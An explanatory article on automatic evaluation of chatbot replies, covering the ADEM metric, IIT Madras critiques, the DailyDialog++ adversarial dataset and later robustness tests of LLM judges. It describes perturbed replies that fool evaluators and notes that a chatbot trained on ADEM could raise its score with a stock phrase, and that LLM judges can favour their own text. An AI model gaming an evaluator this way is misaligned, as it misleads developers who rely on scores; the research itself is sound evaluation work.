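# Mitesh Khapra and colleagues on evaluating dialogue systems: the ADEM critique, DailyDialog++ and DEB

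## How a program scores a chatbot's reply, and what ADEM claimed

Dialogue evaluation is the branch of natural language processing that measures how well a chatbot converses. The dependable method is to ask people to rate its replies, but that costs too much to repeat every time a developer changes a setting. Researchers have therefore tried to build programs, called evaluators or metrics, that score replies. Mitesh Khapra, Ananya Sai and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras) studied how reliable these scores are.

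ADEM is a neural network that a Canadian team trained to imitate human ratings of chatbot replies. In *Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019), Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues found that it gave nearly the same score to good, scrambled and irrelevant replies. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020), Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues published DailyDialog++, a dataset of conversations with several good replies and several deliberately misleading bad ones. They also published DEB, an evaluator first trained on 727 million Reddit conversations.

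A bad evaluator does damage because researchers use its scores to decide which chatbot to keep, and a chatbot trained to raise those scores will learn whatever the evaluator wrongly rewards. Large language models now judge conversations too, and they are also biased. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) notes that their verdicts can shift with the order and length of the answers, and can favour text the judging model wrote itself.

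Khapra is a professor at IIT Madras who mostly researches language technology for Indian languages. He also co-founded AI4Bharat, which works on the same technology, according to NDTV's *IIT Madras Professor Mitesh Khapra Named Among TIME's 100 Most Influential People In AI*. Ananya Sai, the first author of both papers, worked on them as Khapra's doctoral student, for a thesis on better ways to evaluate computer-generated text.

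### Why open conversation is hard to score

The context is the conversation so far, the candidate reply is the one that needs a score, and the reference reply is a known good reply that a person wrote to the same context. A developer can check whether a restaurant-booking chatbot booked the table. Small talk offers no such check, so developers usually compare the candidate with the reference, hoping that good replies resemble each other.

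Good replies to the same message often have few words in common. Sai and colleagues give the example of someone asking "Do you want to watch a movie today?" One person might answer "Sure, Avengers infinity war is out", another "I didn't finish my assignment", and a third "Yeah, but will it rain tonight?" All three are sensible, but no two share a word. If one is the reference, any formula that counts matching words will give the other two low scores.

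### Word overlap and embeddings

The best-known formula of that kind is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It counts n-grams, meaning runs of n consecutive words:

BLEU-N = b · exp( Σ βₙ log Pₙ ), summing over n = 1 to N

Pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, βₙ is a weight (usually the same for every n), and b is a penalty for candidates that are too short. If the reference is "I didn't finish my assignment" and the candidate is "I didn't finish my popcorn", four of the five words and three of the four word pairs match. The candidate gets a BLEU-2 score of about 0.77 even though it makes little sense as an answer to the movie question, while the Avengers reply gets 0.

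This works well enough in translation, since a sentence has only so many reasonable translations. BLEU's inventors reported a correlation of 0.99 with human judgement across five translation systems. Two related metrics match a little more loosely. METEOR also accepts synonyms and word stems, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between.

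Embedding metrics are meant to compare meanings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a piece of text, and words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors. The simplest version averages the word vectors in each reply and takes the cosine of the angle between the two averages. Others pair each word with the most similar word in the other reply, or keep only the most extreme value in each position of the vector. These metrics are all untrained, meaning they aren't fitted to human ratings, and none of them uses the context.

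That last omission matters a lot, because a formula that compares only the chatbot's reply and the reference gives the same score even when a different conversation would make the chatbot's reply nonsensical. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which one speaker suggests seeing a movie. The chatbot replies, "Nah, let's do something active," and the reference reply praises a film about Turing. Both are fine replies. If the speaker had instead asked whether the other person had heard of any good movies recently, the reference would still fit but the chatbot's reply would make no sense.

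Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) measured the mismatch in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*. They took 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from a technical-support forum for the Ubuntu operating system, with five replies to each. They had 25 computer science volunteers rate every reply from 1 to 5, and dropped two whose ratings barely agreed with the others'. Then they correlated each metric's scores with the human ratings. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the scores rise exactly in step with people's ratings and 0 means they are no guide to them. Pearson's version measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman's depends only on how the replies rank.

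On Twitter, the best word-overlap metric, BLEU-2, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.36, and the best embedding metric reached 0.23. On Ubuntu, no metric had a correlation distinguishable from zero. The human raters agreed with each other very well. When Liu and colleagues split them into two random groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95.

The same paper gives an example of a metric that looks useful but isn't. On Ubuntu, the embedding-average metric gave a newer chatbot model 0.580 and a basic one 0.130, a gap that would convince most researchers that the metric measured some aspect of quality, but its correlation with human ratings was −0.14.

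Even the weak Twitter result was overstated, because the markers at the start of each utterance that showed who was speaking counted as matching words. When Lowe and colleagues removed them and recalculated the correlations, BLEU-2's Pearson correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.08, and none of the word-overlap correlations remained significant. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) finds that many recent papers still report BLEU and ROUGE as their main measures.

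As a solution, Liu and colleagues suggested training an evaluator on human ratings and letting it use the context. They also worried that learning to judge replies might be no easier than learning to write them.

### How ADEM works

ADEM (Automatic Dialogue Evaluation Model) was an attempt at this by a team that included several of the same researchers. It is a trained metric, meaning that it learns to score replies from examples.

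The examples were 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter contexts, rated from 1 to 5 by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The replies came from four sources so that they would range from awful to good. Two were retrieval programs, which pick an existing message from a stock. TF-IDF matches on distinctive words, and the Dual Encoder is a neural network. The third source was HRED, a neural network that writes new replies, and the fourth was people. To get more replies rated within their budget, Lowe and colleagues bought only one rating per reply. On a shared set of contexts, the raters' median agreement was 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team had also tried asking about other qualities, but raters hardly agreed on how informative a reply was (0.31), and their ratings of whether it was on topic mostly repeated their overall rating.

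About 4,000 ratings is far too few to teach a network English, so the team first trained an encoder, a network that turns text into a vector, on unrated Twitter dialogue. Its lower layer processes each utterance word by word and produces a vector for it. Its upper layer processes those vectors in order and produces one for the whole conversation. During this pretraining, a second network used the encoder's output to predict the next turn, which trained the encoder to give similar vectors to contexts likely to continue in similar ways. The team then froze the encoder, so the human ratings never changed it.

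Each vector had 2,000 numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that keeps the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, cut this to 50, because ADEM learned better from shorter vectors. The score is then:

score = (cᵀM r̂ + rᵀN r̂ − α) / β

Here c, r and r̂ are the 50-number vectors for the context, the reference reply and the candidate reply. The small T turns a column into a row so the multiplication works. M and N are 50-by-50 tables of learned weights. Each entry of M weights the product of one number in the context vector and one number in the candidate vector, and cᵀM r̂ adds these weighted products into a single number for how well the candidate suits the context. The term rᵀN r̂ does the same for the candidate and the reference. The constants α and β shift and scale the result so that scores start out between 1 and 5.

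Training changes M and N and nothing else. Both start as the identity matrix, which reduces each term to a plain dot product, and training then adjusts them to make this quantity small:

L = Σ [score − human rating]² + γ‖θ‖

The first part adds up the squared errors over the training replies. In the second part, θ stands for all the entries of M and N, and γ sets a penalty on large entries, which discourages the model from memorising its examples. The penalty matters because M and N hold 5,000 numbers between them and the training set had 2,872 ratings. Another 616 replies were used for tuning and 616 for the final test, and no test context appeared in training. Training on the ratings clearly improved ADEM, since its test correlation with human ratings was −0.01 beforehand, when M and N were still identity matrices.

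### What Lowe and colleagues reported

These are the Pearson correlations with human ratings from the test set:

| Evaluator | Single replies | Averages for four systems |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.120 | 0.308 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.073 | −0.536 |
| ROUGE | 0.147 | 0.268 |
| ADEM | 0.436 | 0.954 |

This was a big improvement for single replies over anything available in 2017. A version of ADEM with only the context term reached 0.363, and one with only the reference term reached 0.360, so each comparison helped. ADEM also gave high scores to many good replies that word overlap had missed. People rated 237 of the test replies 4 or higher. BLEU-2 and ROUGE both put 146 of these near the bottom of the scale, and ADEM scored 60 of those 146 above 4.

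Still, a correlation of 0.436 means that ADEM's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the ratings (0.436² ≈ 0.19). Some of the rest is noise that no evaluator could predict, because only one person rated each reply and another might well have chosen a different number. The correlation of 0.95 that Liu and colleagues found between groups of raters would therefore be an unfair standard for ADEM.

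The system-level correlation of 0.954 looks far better but deserves less weight. The researchers averaged ADEM's scores for each source of replies and compared those averages with the averages of people's scores. There were four sources, one of them human, so the correlation is calculated from only four points. Chance alone would produce a correlation that strong almost one time in twenty. ADEM had also trained on replies from all four sources.

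Developers normally want to score a new chatbot, whose replies ADEM wasn't trained on. Lowe and colleagues tested this by leaving one source out of training and then scoring only that source's replies. The Pearson correlation was 0.196 for TF-IDF, 0.148 for HRED, 0.148 for human replies and 0.027 for the Dual Encoder, an average of 0.130 (0.145 by Spearman's measure). They concluded that ADEM generalised to everything except the Dual Encoder. That seems generous, because at the usual threshold the HRED result was not statistically significant on either measure, and the result for human replies was significant only on Spearman's. Part of the drop is probably unavoidable, since replies from one source tend to vary less in quality than replies from four, and a narrower range lowers any correlation. But Ryan Lowe later disclosed on the site ML Retrospectives that the team had also tried ADEM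 on the Twitter replies from the 2016 study, found no correlation with human ratings, and not mentioned it in the paper.

The ADEM paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main conference in the area, according to Lowe's publication list at McGill University.

Lowe and colleagues acknowledged some weaknesses. People tend to rate short replies higher, because short replies are often generic and a generic reply suits almost any context. (The paper reports the correlation between length and rating as 0.27, but its argument implies a negative correlation.) To keep ADEM from using length as a shortcut, the team rebalanced the training examples by length and score. They still expected a model that predicts human ratings to favor generic replies, as people do, even though developers don't want a chatbot that answers everything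 with "I'm not sure."

They also found ADEM "too conservative" because it gave middling or low scores to replies that people rated highly. They blamed the squared error in the training objective. If a reply seems equally likely to deserve a 1 or a 5, a guess of 3 has the smallest expected squared error, so scores for uncertain cases move towards the average. Correlation doesn't reveal this problem, because shrinking every score's distance from the average by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged. ADEM could have the same correlation of 0.436 whether its scores for a good reply and a bad one were two points apart or a tenth of a point apart.

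## How ADEM fails when replies are altered

Sai and colleagues measured how much ADEM's scores differed between good and bad replies. They scored replies that people had already approved, then damaged the same replies and scored them again.

The conversations came from a Microsoft Research collection of three-turn Twitter exchanges, each rated at least 4 out of 5 on average by three crowdworkers. ADEM gave the replies an average score of only 2.75, with a standard deviation of 0.34, even though each reply was also used as its own reference.

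A low average wouldn't matter much by itself, because a developer who only wants to rank replies could stretch the scale. But the altered replies got about the same scores:

| Reply | Mean score | Correlation with original's score | Scored above original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | – | – |
| Words reversed | 2.75 | 0.52 | 48.66% |
| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 0.68 | 47.02% |
| Random words repeated | 2.70 | 0.91 | 37.57% |
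| Nouns only | 2.73 | 0.29 | 50.64% |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 0.55 | 64.41% |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 2.83 | 0.79 | 68.03% |
| "Fantastic! How are you?" | 3.18 | 0.34 | 86.93% |

The correlations suggest that ADEM responds to word order but doesn't penalize bad word order, which differs slightly from Sai and colleagues' conclusion that it ignores syntax and meaning. If word order had no effect, a reply and its reversed version would get the same score, and the correlation between original and reversed scores would be 1. It is only 0.52, so reversing the words changes the scores a lot, but they rise about as often as they fall. Removing the punctuation changes the scores almost as much as reversing the words.

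Sai and colleagues had people rate 150 replies for each of four edits. People hardly minded missing punctuation, rating those replies 4.83 on average. Replies averaged 4.6 after a list of 25 common words such as "the" and "of" was removed, 4.2 after a longer list of such words was removed, and 2.78 when only the nouns, pronouns and verbs remained.

Khapra and colleagues collected no human ratings for reversed or jumbled replies. They assumed that a good evaluator would score them low, which is safe for most sentences. The best evidence against ADEM is probably the nouns, pronouns and verbs edit, because human raters scored those replies much lower, while ADEM's average score rose slightly, to 2.80.

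### Replies that score too high

When the reply just repeated the context, ADEM scored it 3.03, higher than the real reply. This may be because ADEM's formula includes a term that compares the reply with the context, and a copy is as similar to the context as a reply can be.

Sai and colleagues also trained a chatbot so briefly that they expected its replies to be poor. ADEM gave those replies an average score of 2.64. The researchers then swapped the roles, making the human reply the candidate and the chatbot's reply the reference. A person would still recognise the human reply as good, but ADEM's average was 2.60. The swap barely changes the reference term (and doesn't change it at all when N has its starting value), so ADEM could only have told the two replies apart by comparing them with the context.

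The result for "Fantastic! How are you?" is the most worrying in the table for anyone who wants to train a chatbot on ADEM's scores. ADEM scored this stock phrase higher than the true reply in 86.93% of conversations, so a chatbot could raise its score by giving that answer to everyone. Other stock phrases scored lower, with "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" averaging 2.65 and "I will do" averaging 2.69.

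Another test was a search for replies that ADEM scored highly. ADEM gave the replies found an average of 3.93, but people gave its top choices an average of 1.9 across 250 samples. In one conversation, a person said they were getting over a cold. ADEM gave 2.9 to the real reply, a hope that the cold would clear up soon, and 3.9 to an offer of an autographed copy of something. Human annotators gave the real reply 5 and the offer 1.

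Any imperfect evaluator would show some of this gap, because picking the highest of many scores also picks out the largest errors. But training a chatbot to raise its ADEM score involves the same kind of search, so the result is a fair warning about using ADEM for training.

For the movie question from the previous section, with "Will it rain tonight?" as the reference, ADEM gave an exact copy of the reference 2.22, the lowest of six scores. It gave the highest score, 2.70, to "? tonight rain it will".

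### Does the formula explain the failures?

Sai and colleagues attributed these failures to ADEM's scoring formula. They were right that the formula can't reject certain bad replies, but their claim that it pushes the vectors for all replies close together isn't sound.

Within one conversation the context and the reference are fixed, so the formula reduces to:

score = a · r̂ − b, where a = (Mᵀc + Nᵀr) / β and b = α / β

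This is linear in r̂, the candidate's vector. Halfway between two replies' vectors, the score must be halfway between their scores.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with c = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1). Let M and N be identity matrices, α = −1 and β = 1. A reply with the vector (x, y) then scores x + y + 1. Two good replies at (3, 0) and (0, 3) both score 4, and so does the point halfway between them, (1.5, 1.5). ADEM therefore gives a reply at that point a 4 even if the reply is nonsense. Changing M and N wouldn't help, because any values that give both good replies a 4 also give the midpoint a 4.

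The argument holds for the straight line through the two vectors, but Sai and colleagues went too far by applying it to the whole subspace that the vectors span. In the example, (1, 0) lies in that subspace and scores only 2. They also didn't show that any real bad reply lies on such a line, so this is a limit on what ADEM can learn, not a demonstrated cause of the scores in the table. They suggested a non-linear formula, which could give a low score between two high ones.

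To support their claim that ADEM's reply vectors cluster together, Sai and colleagues measured conicity, the average cosine between each vector in a set and the set's mean vector. It is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. Chandrahas, Sharma and Talukdar (2018) had found high conicity in models of knowledge graphs (networks of facts) that score by multiplying vectors. ADEM also multiplies vectors, and Sai and colleagues found a conicity of 0.59 for its vectors of 200,000 Twitter replies. They concluded that ADEM's scoring formula had made the vectors cluster and that this was why the scores were so similar.

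ADEM's formula could not have moved the vectors, because Lowe and colleagues froze the encoder before they trained on the human ratings. The 0.59 must therefore have come from the earlier training, the text itself or the step that shortened the vectors. This objection doesn't come from a published critique, but it follows from how the ADEM paper describes the training.

The mathematical argument for clustering also has a gap, though this too is an inference from the equations, not a published criticism. Sai and colleagues reasoned that bringing two replies' vectors closer would let a small step between them produce a larger change in score. But they held the difference between the two scores fixed while shrinking the distance, and in a linear formula the difference shrinks with the distance. In the example above, (0, 0) scores 1 and (3, 0) scores 4, a difference of 3 over a distance of 3.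 If the second reply moves to (1.5, 0), it scores 2.5, a difference of 1.5 over a distance of 1.5. The score still changes by one point per unit of distance, so clustering does not make it more sensitive.

A conicity of 0.59 doesn't indicate especially tight clustering either, since a cosine of 0.59 corresponds to an angle of about 54 degrees. Sai and colleagues didn't report the conicity of a similar encoder with a different scoring formula, which would have been the natural comparison.

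Squared-error training better explains the bunching. Lowe and colleagues had already blamed it for ADEM's cautious scores. For a well-fitted model trained this way, the standard deviation of the predictions equals the standard deviation of the ratings multiplied by the correlation between the two. ADEM's test correlation was 0.436, so its scores should be less than half as spread out as people's. The penalty on large weights in M and N would reduce the spread further.

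That still doesn't explain why reversed replies score as well as normal ones, but the training data probably does. People had written about three quarters of the rated replies, counting the existing messages that the retrieval programs picked, so Lowe and colleagues didn't ask for fluency ratings. ADEM was trained on hardly any examples of scrambled text with a low rating, so it had little chance to learn that scrambling is bad.

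### Ryan Lowe's retrospective

Lowe largely agreed that ADEM didn't work well. In the 2019 ML Retrospectives post that disclosed the failed Twitter test, Lowe called ADEM's generalisation "quite poor" and said that nobody, to Lowe's knowledge, had used it to evaluate a dialogue system. In The Gradient's *Introducing Retrospectives*, Lowe added that several researchers had tried ADEM on their own data and found it didn't work very well.

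The post includes a check by a student who wrote to the team after using ADEM to score 84 hand-made replies in seven groups. Short replies averaged 3.5 whether or not they were relevant. Long relevant replies averaged 3.1, long irrelevant ones 2.7, and a group labelled "trash" 2.9. The sample is tiny, but it came from someone outside both research teams, and it suggests that ADEM scores short replies higher. Lowe attributed this to the crowdworkers who wrote the human replies. The team had paid them little and hadn't rewarded longer answers, so they wrote the shortest acceptable replies. Rebalancing the training examples by length probably hadn't fixed this.

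Lowe also admitted to cherry-picking the paper's examples of ADEM's scores. Two showed ADEM doing well and one showed it doing badly. Lowe recalled looking for cases outside the range from 2 to 3, where most of the scores fell. This independently supports Sai and colleagues' finding that ADEM's scores bunch together.

The post mentions "a great recent paper" that analyzes ADEM and tests it with adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make it fail. The description fits *Re-evaluating ADEM*, although the post's text doesn't name it.

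### The same method on later evaluators

The IIT Madras group went on to fix a weakness in its own test, which was that the researchers had mostly decided for themselves how much each edit should lower the score. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, asked 15 computer science graduates to say how much damage each type of edit does. They wrote 34 edit templates for six tasks, including dialogue, translation and summarisation, and applied them to 25 metrics. For each edit they calculated:

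deviation = (human score after − before) − (metric score after − before)

All scores run from 0 to 1. If people think an edit lowers quality by 0.7 and the metric falls by only 0.1, the deviation is −0.7 + 0.1 = −0.6, and the metric underestimates the loss of quality.

Some of the metrics that correlate best with human judgments failed badly on this test. BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore, which use pretrained language models to compare texts, gave nearly the same score after "not" was added to a translation or a name or number was changed. BLEURT and MoverScore detected jumbled words, but BERTScore didn't.

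In dialogue, no metric lowered its scores enough for generic replies such as "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" This result is harder to interpret. The annotators penalized those replies heavily because a chatbot that often produces them is a bad chatbot. But a single such reply can be sensible, so accepting it may not be a mistake when replies are scored one at a time.

By 2024 the group was testing large language models as evaluators. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) built a set of 2,400 altered answers to questions and instructions. Students checked the alterations by hand. Of the altered answers, 516 were harmless rewordings and the rest contained errors, such as a wrong date or a broken formula. On average, the five evaluator models missed the resulting drop in quality more than half the time.

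GPT-4-Turbo, the best of them without a reference answer, failed to lower its score for 54% of the factual errors and 25% of the reasoning errors when asked for a score and an explanation. Giving it a detailed marking guide raised these rates to 73% and 33%. This may be partly because the guide used a scale from 1 to 3, and a small error might not justify losing a third of the scale. A scale from 1 to 5 helped slightly.

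GPT-4-Turbo's misses fell to 11% and 4% when it was given a correct reference answer, but this comparison isn't quite fair. The reference test counted an error as missed only if the evaluator gave the altered answer full marks, so a very strict evaluator would score well. Llama-3-70B missed at most 5% of errors in any category by this measure, but it also gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless rewordings.

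These were long answers, with subtler damage than reversed words. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, returned to conversation and reused many of the 2019 edits, including "Fantastic! How are you?" They added others, such as putting "user:" in front of a good reply. Instead of comparing averages, they counted how often an altered reply beat the original. (Their text defines "success rate" as how often the original wins, but their results table and discussion use it to mean the opposite.)

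UniEval, an evaluator that answers yes-or-no questions about a reply, was much better than ADEM at spotting ungrammatical replies. On DailyDialog, a dataset of everyday conversations, ungrammatical replies fooled it only 3% of the time, but replies that repeated the context fooled it 76% of the time. On Topical-Chat, which has longer replies, repeated context fooled it just 4% of the time. Vasselli and colleagues suspected that the length helped, but UniEval's training on material derived from Topical-Chat could also explain the difference.

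They also compared two ways of getting a score from GPT-4o. In the direct version, the model gives a score from 1 to 5. The weighted version averages the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. On DailyDialog, the two versions had similar correlations with human ratings (0.562 for direct and 0.526 for weighted), but the altered replies fooled the direct version 10% of the time and the weighted version 3%.

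Most of that gap came from the speaker labels, on which the direct version failed 27% of the time and the weighted version 3%. Vasselli and colleagues attributed this to ties, because a good reply and the same reply with "user:" in front easily get the same score when scores are whole numbers. The direct version was therefore often giving the two replies the same score, which is less serious than preferring the worse one, but neither problem was visible in the correlations with human ratings.

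More recent results depend heavily on the judging model. At a 2025 shared task where language models wrote questions, answered them and marked the answers, the organisers shuffled the words of some answers and replaced others with unrelated material. Gemma-3-27b's average rating fell from 82.90 to 32.86, according to *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025). When the organisers altered or replaced the questions instead, Gemma's average fell to 59.44. The much smaller Mistral-7b fell only from 62.47 to 57.65.

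Researchers now package this kind of test as software. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) generates both edits that should change a judge's verdict and edits that shouldn't, such as a new layout. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) gives a judge an original answer and a damaged copy, in both orders, and checks which one it prefers. The damage includes shuffled sentences, missing names and repeated text. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, preferred the original in 81.5% of its English verdicts, leaving out ties, and in 66% of its Swahili ones. Its Swahili verdict stayed the same in both orders only 48% of the time. KC tested only this model, with ten original answers per language, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest judges available in 2026.

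*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) leaves the reply unchanged and reverses the marking criterion instead. A judge that follows the criterion should then reverse its verdict. On 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the judge did so for only 16.8% of replies by a Gemma model and 32.2% of replies by a Llama model. Tests that only damage replies would miss this failure, because a judge can give scrambled text a low score even if its verdicts hardly depend on the criterion.

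## DailyDialog++: several good replies and several misleading ones

A chatbot can make crude errors, such as scrambled words and stock phrases, but it can also write a fluent sentence on the right subject that makes no sense as an answer. For their 2020 paper, Sai and colleagues had people write about 57,000 such replies and about 95,000 good ones.

### Why random bad replies teach too little

A trained evaluator needs examples of bad replies as well as good ones. Most conversation datasets record only what people said, which gives one good reply per context and no bad ones. Developers avoided having to write bad replies by using replies from other conversations, called random negatives.

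RUBER, a trained metric from Peking University, used them. Part of it compares the candidate with the reference. The other part is a network that scores how well a reply suits the context, and its training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = max(0, Δ − s(c, r) + s(c, r⁻))

Here s is the network's score, c the context, r the good reply, r⁻ the random negative, and Δ the margin by which the good reply should outscore the random one. If Δ is 0.5, the good reply scores 0.9 and the random one scores 0.1, the loss is zero and training makes no correction for this pair.

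The network can do that just by detecting whether the reply and the context are about the same subject, because a sentence from another conversation is usually about something else. A nonsensical reply on the right subject might score 0.85, and nothing in the training would lower that score.

Some random negatives are also good replies, since a sentence like "I'd love to" suits many conversations. Sai and colleagues report a check in which about 95% of the random replies were irrelevant. The random replies are probably clean enough for training, but even a perfect evaluator would score only about 97.5% on a test with equal numbers of good and random replies.

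### Building the dataset

Sai and colleagues built DailyDialog++ from DailyDialog, a set of 13,118 conversations that Li, Su and colleagues (2017) collected from websites where people practise everyday English. Each conversation has two speakers and about eight turns. Sai and colleagues chose DailyDialog because its text was clean and covered many ordinary subjects, while posts from Twitter and Reddit are noisy. They cut the longer conversations into pieces, which gave them 19,071 contexts.

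Annotators wrote five more good replies for every context. They were told to avoid short stock answers such as "Okay", which would suit almost any context.

For 11,429 of the contexts, annotators also wrote five adversarial negatives, meaning irrelevant replies that look relevant. They had to pick words from the context, ignoring common ones like "you" and "are", and work them into a reply that didn't fit. They could also use related words, such as synonyms, antonyms, words that sound the same, or words that often appear nearby (the instructions gave "flexibility" and "injuries" for "acrobatics"). Other annotators then checked the replies and corrected them where necessary.

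In one of the paper's examples, a speaker boasts of doing 30 push-ups a minute, calls it "a piece of cake" and adds "believe it or not". The other speaker says that's impossible. One good reply tells the doubter to start a timer, and another reveals that the speaker is a fitness trainer. Neither repeats much of the conversation. The misleading replies borrow from it like this:

| Misleading reply | What it borrows |
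|---|---|
| Tells someone to push up a window and look out for a minute | "push", "up" and "minute", with "push up" now about a window |
| Offers a piece of cake before the gym | "piece of cake", now meaning real cake, plus the related word "gym" |
| Praises the television show *Ripley's Believe It or Not* and its nearly impossible feats | "believe it or not" and "impossible" |
| Mentions having enough time for treadmill exercises | No distinctive word, only the subject of exercise |
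| Asks whether the other person wants 40 squats | The pattern of "30 push-ups", with a new number and exercise |

A program that counts shared words would mistake the first three for good replies. Only one that compares subjects would make that mistake with the treadmill reply. The squats reply is borderline, because someone could say it as a joke.

### Good replies against random ones

Sai and colleagues tested whether evaluators could separate the five good replies to a context from five bad ones. They used two measures. Accuracy is the share of replies that an evaluator puts on the correct side of a cut-off score, and guessing would get 50%. The point-biserial correlation doesn't need a cut-off. It is Pearson's correlation for cases where one of the two quantities has only two values, here good and bad. With equal numbers of each, it simplifies to:

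r = (mean score of good replies − mean score of bad replies) / 2s

where s is the standard deviation of all the scores. If good replies average 0.7, bad ones average 0.5 and s is 0.2, the correlation is 0.5. As with other correlations, bunched scores like ADEM's don't lower it by themselves.

The first experiment used random negatives, which are replies taken from unrelated conversations. With a single reference, BLEU-1 had an accuracy of 61.26% and BERTScore had 63.71%. With several references, a metric can compare the candidate with each one and use the best or average score. This raised BLEU-1 to about 70% and BERTScore to about 69%, but both still got about three replies in ten wrong.

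The trained metrics varied a lot. ADEM reached only 64.74%, even after Sai and colleagues fine-tuned it on the new data, which was worse than counting the words a reply shared with several references. RUBER-Large, a bigger version of RUBER, was the best of the older designs at 82.36%.

### Good replies against misleading ones

The second experiment kept the good replies and replaced the random negatives with adversarial ones. The evaluators had still trained only on random negatives. Two of them use BERT, a language model that Google pretrained on a large amount of text. BERT+DNN passes BERT's vectors to a small neural network, and the BERT regressor uses BERT to predict a score. The paper's results leave out ADEM, but the dataset's website, IIT Madras' *DailyDialog++*, includes it and gives most of the correlations:

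| Evaluator | Accuracy, random negatives | Accuracy, adversarial negatives | Correlation, adversarial negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBER-Large | 82.4% | 68.9% | 0.42 |
| RUBER | 78.2% | 65.0% | 0.35 |
| BERT+DNN | 74.7% | 60.1% | 0.29 |
| BERT regressor | 73.4% | 67.6% | – |
| ADEM | 64.7% | 64.4% | 0.37 |

If the cut-off stays the same, the evaluator's verdicts on the good replies can't change, so the whole drop comes from the bad replies. These make up half the test, so the drop on them is twice the overall drop. BERT+DNN lost 14.5 points overall, which means that it rejected about 29 percentage points fewer of the bad replies.

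ADEM's accuracy hardly fell, but it was already low. Reply length may also have helped, since the misleading replies average 13.8 words and the good ones 10.13, and Lowe's retrospective suggested that ADEM favours short replies. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

Sai and colleagues left the untrained metrics out of this experiment because those metrics don't use the context, and the annotators had taken words from the context to write the misleading replies. That's reasonable, but a result for BLEU would still have been useful, because good replies often repeat words from the context too, so a misleading reply could match a reference by accident.

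The size of the problem also depends on the model. In *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) trained a BERT classifier with random negatives that scored 77.82% on the adversarial test, compared with 60% to 69% for the models in the table. Their model also used information about which speaker said what, and had extra pretraining on the dataset's text. Random negatives are still a poor way to train an evaluator, since the same model scored 89.34% when tested on random negatives.

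The misleading replies are much easier for large language models. In *DRE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) had several of these models classify DailyDialog++ replies. GPT-4 correctly rejected 97.40% of the adversarial negatives but accepted only 80.43% of the good replies. GPT-3.5 rejected 91.01% and accepted just 59.36%. These models are now old, and a more lenient cut-off would presumably have accepted more of the good replies. Still, their main difficulty was recognizing that many different answers can be right, which the five good replies were meant to test.

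### Five replies from one source

Five good replies are a small sample of what people might say. They make the test fairer to unusual replies, but a metric that relies on matching a reference can still reject a good reply that resembles none of the five.

The conversations also cover a narrow range. They are all practice dialogues in English, and they read that way. Li and colleagues found that three of the ten topics (relationships, ordinary life and work) make up 76% of them. An evaluator that does well on these conversations may do worse on slang, arguments or long conversations that change subject.

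The most serious published criticism of DailyDialog is that it contains duplicates. Li and colleagues removed duplicates after collecting the conversations, but Wen, Luo and Mou (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, found that 23.15% of test samples were identical to training samples. They suspected that the websites the conversations came from had shared the same learning materials. A chatbot can memorise these samples, which raises its score. One model's BLEU-2 score fell from about 34 on the original test set to about 8 after they removed the near-copies.

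Other counts vary with the definition of a copy. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting*, found that 134 of the 1,000 test conversations have exact copies in the training set. *Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models* (2022) also counts conversations of equal length that share at least three turns, and finds 228.

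These figures are for the original DailyDialog, and the rate in DailyDialog++ could differ, though Sai and colleagues mention in a footnote that some contexts repeat. Repetition probably does less harm in their dataset because annotators wrote new replies, so memorizing the original reply to a context wouldn't help an evaluator identify the good ones. Copies across the training and test sets could still make trained metrics look slightly better than they are, but they can't affect untrained metrics such as BLEU.

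### Getting a program to write the misleading replies

Writing adversarial negatives by hand is slow and expensive, so other researchers tried to automate it. Gupta and colleagues used two methods based on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The first, mask-and-fill, deletes parts of a sentence related to the context and has the model fill the gaps as if the sentence belonged to a different conversation. In one example, a sentence about enjoying a hotel stay becomes one about enjoying something "at the marriage".

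In the second method, the model generates a reply from keywords in the real context, along with an unrelated conversation. For a question about how long it took to get a licence, the model produced a promise to bring "our license and documents". A variant called Key-sem sometimes replaces a keyword with a related word, much as the human annotators did.

Classifiers trained on these replies got about 87% on the DailyDialog++ adversarial test, up from 77.82% with random negatives alone. Training on the human-written replies gave 91.22%.

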